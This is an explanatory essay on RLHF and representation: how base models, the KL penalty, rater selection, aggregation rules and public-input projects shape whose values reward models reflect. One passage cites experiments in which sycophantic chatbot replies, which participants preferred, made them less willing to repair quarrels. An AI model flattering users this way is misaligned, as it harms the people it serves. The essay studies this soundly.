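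The new study covered ten leading open reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama ranked words about agency (achieving individual goals), such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma did so for words about communion (relationships with others), such as "friends". The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations. It also appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assign to these words before any preference training.

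Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In separate experiments, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That still didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third model family. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

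One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" may make little difference to advice about a tax return. The controlled experiments also used small models, but they show that two developers could hire the same raters, use the same instructions and still get reward models with different values.

The base model also has a second influence, because the policy starts from it and the KL penalty discourages moving away from it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a religious answer to the message about a loss, the reward model fits this split exactly, and the starting policy writes such an answer 2% of the time. With the penalty's weight, β, at 1, the best policy writes it only 4.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 99% of the time. Matching the raters' 70% would require a β of about 0.18, and a prompt with a different starting probability would need a different value. A standard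 training run uses one β for every prompt, so the trained policy does not generally reproduce the raters' proportions.

### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models directly with groups of people. The study used seven open models and 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. A reward model scores each possible answer, and the exponential formula from the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into percentages. The match with a group on a question is

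1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages) / (N − 1).

N is the number of possible answers, and the distance is the average number of steps responses would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. Suppose a reward model gives "agree", "neither" and "disagree" scores of 1, 0 and 0, which convert to probabilities of 58%, 21% and 21%. If a group's answers were 20%, 30% and 50%, the match would be 0.67.

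The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, so different models tended to match the same groups best. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.42 for education, 0.3 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship.

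A weakness in the measure could explain part of this ordering. A reward model that gave all three answers the same score would favour none of them, yet its match with the group in the example would be 0.85, higher than that of the model that favoured "agree". Any model with nearly equal scores will match groups whose answers are evenly spread, and will seem to represent groups with firm, shared views badly.

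The results also seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose language models leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, and a reward model's score for a short survey answer may be a poor guide to the full replies that a chatbot writes. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, so the ranking of groups may not hold for current reward models. All seven models had scored well on a standard benchmark, so benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal these differences.

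Elle tried three kinds of prompt to tell reward models which group to represent, such as an instruction to answer as a woman would. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the prompt.

Further preference training doesn't reliably correct the problem either. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) examines how well language models simulate the values of different countries, before and after preference training. Most of the trained models were no more accurate than the originals, and few treated countries more equally. Data labelled by people usually preserved accuracy at least as well as data labelled by GPT, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing raters with AI models when the aim is to represent people.

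### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025; presented at AAAI 2026) tested whether it matters who supplies the ratings when the base model has so much influence. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then used DPO to train seven language models separately on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

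| Group whose ratings trained the model | Comparison group | Average difference in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 3.5 points less toxic |
| Liberals | Conservatives | 4.9 points more emotionally aware |
| White participants | Black participants | 4.6 points more emotionally aware |

The choice of raters therefore has a measurable but modest effect. The direction of the effect reflects how the groups rated the original responses. Men found them less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. When raters already think well of a response, training on their ratings changes the model's behavior less.

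Whether the differences are improvements, as Ali and colleagues describe them, depends on who judges the output. They used GPT-4o mini as the judge, after checking that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If its ratings of emotional awareness are closer to those of White liberals, it will give lower marks to a model that has correctly learned from another group's ratings. To find out whether training on a group's ratings produces a model that serves that group better, the researchers would have to ask members of each group to compare the trained models.

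Raters within each group also often disagreed. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups. "The female preference" or "the conservative preference" therefore already combines the preferences of people who disagree.

The way the researchers handled this disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. They trained models to be less toxic using every individual rating, the average rating for each response, the majority's rating, one rater's rating, or only the responses on which all raters agreed:

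| Ratings used | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 24.2 points |
| Average | 22.9 points |
| Majority | 15.8 points |
| One rater, chosen arbitrarily | 14.6 points |
| Unanimous responses only | 3.9 points |

Some of the difference comes from the amount of data. Each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all gives the model roughly three times as much data as keeping one per response, while keeping only the unanimous responses leaves about 15% of them. But averaging leaves one rating per response, just as a majority vote does, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that a majority vote loses useful information, such as a "very toxic" rating from one rater in three.

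### Who writes the instructions

Raters' influence also depends on the question they answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension model, they apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. In the evidence model, they supply information, such as whether a claim is true or what their community finds offensive. In the authority model, they have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the public.

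OpenAI's InstructGPT project is a clear case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions, answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's HH-RLHF project came closer to the evidence model because it mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement.

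These choices can undo careful recruitment. If a company hires a representative sample of the public and asks which answer best fits its policy, the ratings will represent the policy. If it then drops the raters who disagree most with its staff, the sample will no longer be representative. Coyne points out that instructions are often unclear about what the company wants. A rater told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" might apply personal standards, the community's or the company's, so some apparent disagreement about values may be disagreement about the task.

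Coyne recommends having different groups judge different aspects of an answer. A developer might ask pharmacists whether an answer about medication is correct, a representative sample whether it is offensive, and its own trained staff whether it follows company policy. This would keep majority opinion from determining which drug doses are correct, but the developer would still decide which questions go to each group.

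The developer also decides which of the raters' tendencies to treat as mistakes. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a method for removing systematic rater bias from preference data. It says that the data can't show which attributes reflect bias and which reflect quality, and that the people affected should help decide. If raters prefer long answers, for example, a developer could correct for length as a distraction or reward it as a sign of thoroughness.

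The aggregation rule, discussed earlier, then affects whose preferences the model represents. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, adds that a reward model can meet a fairness requirement even when the policy trained on it doesn't. In the example of the religious answer, the reward model matched the raters' split, but at most values of β the policy didn't.

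### Two public-input projects

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public about the written standards behind their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The experiment built on constitutional AI, a method in which a language model evaluates responses against a list of written principles. In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec.

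| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 US adults | More than 1,000 people in several countries |
| Task | Propose principles and vote on other people's | Rank sample responses and explain the choice |
| Use of the results | A constitution for an experimental model | A check on the existing Model Spec |
| Adopted by the company | A principle about disability rights in Claude's constitution | Some revisions to the Model Spec |

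Anthropic's participants had more control over the agenda, because they could suggest principles that nobody at the company had thought of. The selection favoured statements supported across groups that voted differently, much as a bridging score does. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own, but the public's full list of principles applied only to the experimental model.

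OpenAI's participants came from more countries and judged concrete responses, which may be easier than judging an abstract principle. Their influence was less direct because OpenAI's researchers had to infer rules from their rankings, and the company then chose which of the resulting proposals to adopt. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the existing Model Spec.

Coyne thinks Collective Constitutional AI probably combines authority and evidence. The public chooses the principles, and the language model provides evidence from its pretraining data about what the words mean. This gives the base model another way to influence the result, because a principle such as "be impartial" has little effect until a model interprets "impartial".

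Both projects were consultations, since neither company had to apply the results to its products. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer presents its raters as independent experts or representatives while keeping most of the control. If the system then causes harm, some of the blame appears to fall on the public. A company can reduce this risk by publishing which proposals it rejected and why, so that outsiders can see how much influence participants had.

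### Three meanings of "represents"

A model can represent a population by resembling it, by having its authorisation, or by serving its interests. It can do any of these without the others, so anyone who claims that a model represents people needs to specify which they mean.

Wu and Bodhwani describe three versions of **resemblance**, a statistical property. A model can give each answer as often as people in the population do, adopt a particular group's view on request, or cover the range of views people hold. The last can suit a single reply about car-free streets, because one reply can set out several positions. None of the studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

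Matching the split in users' preferences can do users little good if the system has no information about who is asking. A chatbot could reproduce the 70–30 split about sleep advice by giving a random 30% of users the short answer and the rest the formatted plan. Only 58% of users would then get the answer they prefer, compared with 70% if everyone got the formatted plan.

**Authorisation** depends on procedure. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority over other people's chatbots, but that a random and representative group might have some, as a jury does. The developer must also agree to be bound by the group's decisions. PRISM's census-matched samples meet part of the first condition, but nobody gave the participants' ratings any power over a deployed system. Authorisation does not require resemblance, since an elected council may look nothing like its residents and still have the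 right to approve a statement on their behalf.

**Serving interests** means making people better off, even when they would choose something else. This can conflict with resemblance. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a quarrel, so a model that reproduced their preferences perfectly might still harm them.

Raters' choices may also not reveal preferences at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotation responses don't, and that developers should settle this before they worry about aggregation. For example, someone who has never thought about how a chatbot should discuss grief will still pick an answer when the form requires one. If that choice is arbitrary, counting it accurately doesn't serve the person's interests.

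Appealing to raters' interests is also risky, because somebody has to decide what those interests are. A developer that overrules raters for their own good might be protecting them from flattery or imposing its own taste. Authorisation helps because people can agree in advance to some limits on how far a model caters to what they later find appealing. For example, a representative group could approve a rule that a chatbot should mention the other person's side of a quarrel, even though its members might not enjoy this when they are the ones quarrelling.

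### Which population counts

All three meanings require a population, and changing the population can change the answer even when nobody changes their mind. In the council's example, 600 of every 1,000 residents are cyclists and 400 are drivers, so draft P wins a vote. Suppose another 400 people drive into the city to work and share the resident drivers' preference. If they count too, drivers make up 57%, and draft Q wins.

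Users are the easiest population to measure, because they produce feedback as they use a product. But this feedback gives more weight to people who use the system often or are more inclined to rate answers. Somebody who rates 100 answers a day has 100 times as much influence on a pooled model as somebody who rates one, unless the developer corrects for it. People who quit because the system served them badly also no longer give ratings, so a product that suits only a narrow group can seem widely popular.

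Citizens are a more natural choice when the question concerns public rules, such as how a chatbot should discuss an election. They have equal standing whether or not they use the product, and governments and survey companies know how to sample them. But a chatbot has users in many countries. A sample of US adults has no obvious authority over how the chatbot answers someone in Brazil, and a sample of the world's population would give Brazilians little say over answers that mostly affect them.

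A system may affect people who are neither its users nor citizens of the same country. When a chatbot tells a man that he was right to ignore his sister's calls, the sister is affected, but she never sees the reply and can't rate it. Preference data from users will leave out such people, however many users are recruited. Developers could ask raters to judge the reply from the sister's position, but the raters would be predicting her interests, and she still wouldn't be consulted.

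Whose preferences a model should represent depends on the decision. Users' preferences should count most for tone and length, which affect hardly anyone else. The preferences of citizens and affected people should count more the further a reply's consequences reach beyond the conversation. This is a rough guide, since a developer still has to judge where those consequences end.

### What a minority is owed

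*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a model trained on aggregated preferences may be fundamentally unsuitable for people who consistently disagree with the majority. Within the limits discussed earlier, personalisation can address much of this objection when each user receives a separate answer.

Personalisation may still serve people with minority views less well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that predictors of individual raters' judgements are more accurate for people who agree more with other raters. Having more annotations from a person made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that collecting more data from people with minority views may not improve predictions for them. Developers should therefore report accuracy for these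 raters separately.

A majority vote may be reasonable when everyone must share one output. Coyne notes that majority rule has a stronger claim on those who lose if they can expect to win on other questions. Whether they can depends on how opinions on different questions are correlated. Suppose a developer settles ten questions, each by 70 to 30. If opinions on them are independent, a given person has about a six in a million chance of losing every time, but if the same 30% hold the minority view throughout, they lose all ten. The totals are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from anonymous ratings whether a developer is always overruling the same group.

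A group that always loses has a good claim to some protection, such as a guaranteed share of decisions or a minimum level of utility, but this doesn't require a veto over everything. A bridging rule gives an opposing camp something close to a veto. That suits a note that X displays to everybody, but it would prevent a chatbot from stating a fact that one camp dislikes.

Minorities also have a claim to be heard whatever their numbers, because they may know things that other raters don't. Suppose only one person in 100 would recognise that a phrase insults people with a certain disability. A random group of ten raters has a 90% chance of including nobody who would notice, and even a group of 100 has a 37% chance. Coyne argues that when raters supply evidence about harm, diversity matters more than proportional representation. A developer should then deliberately recruit people with the relevant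 disability, and should not let other raters outvote them on whether the phrase is an insult.
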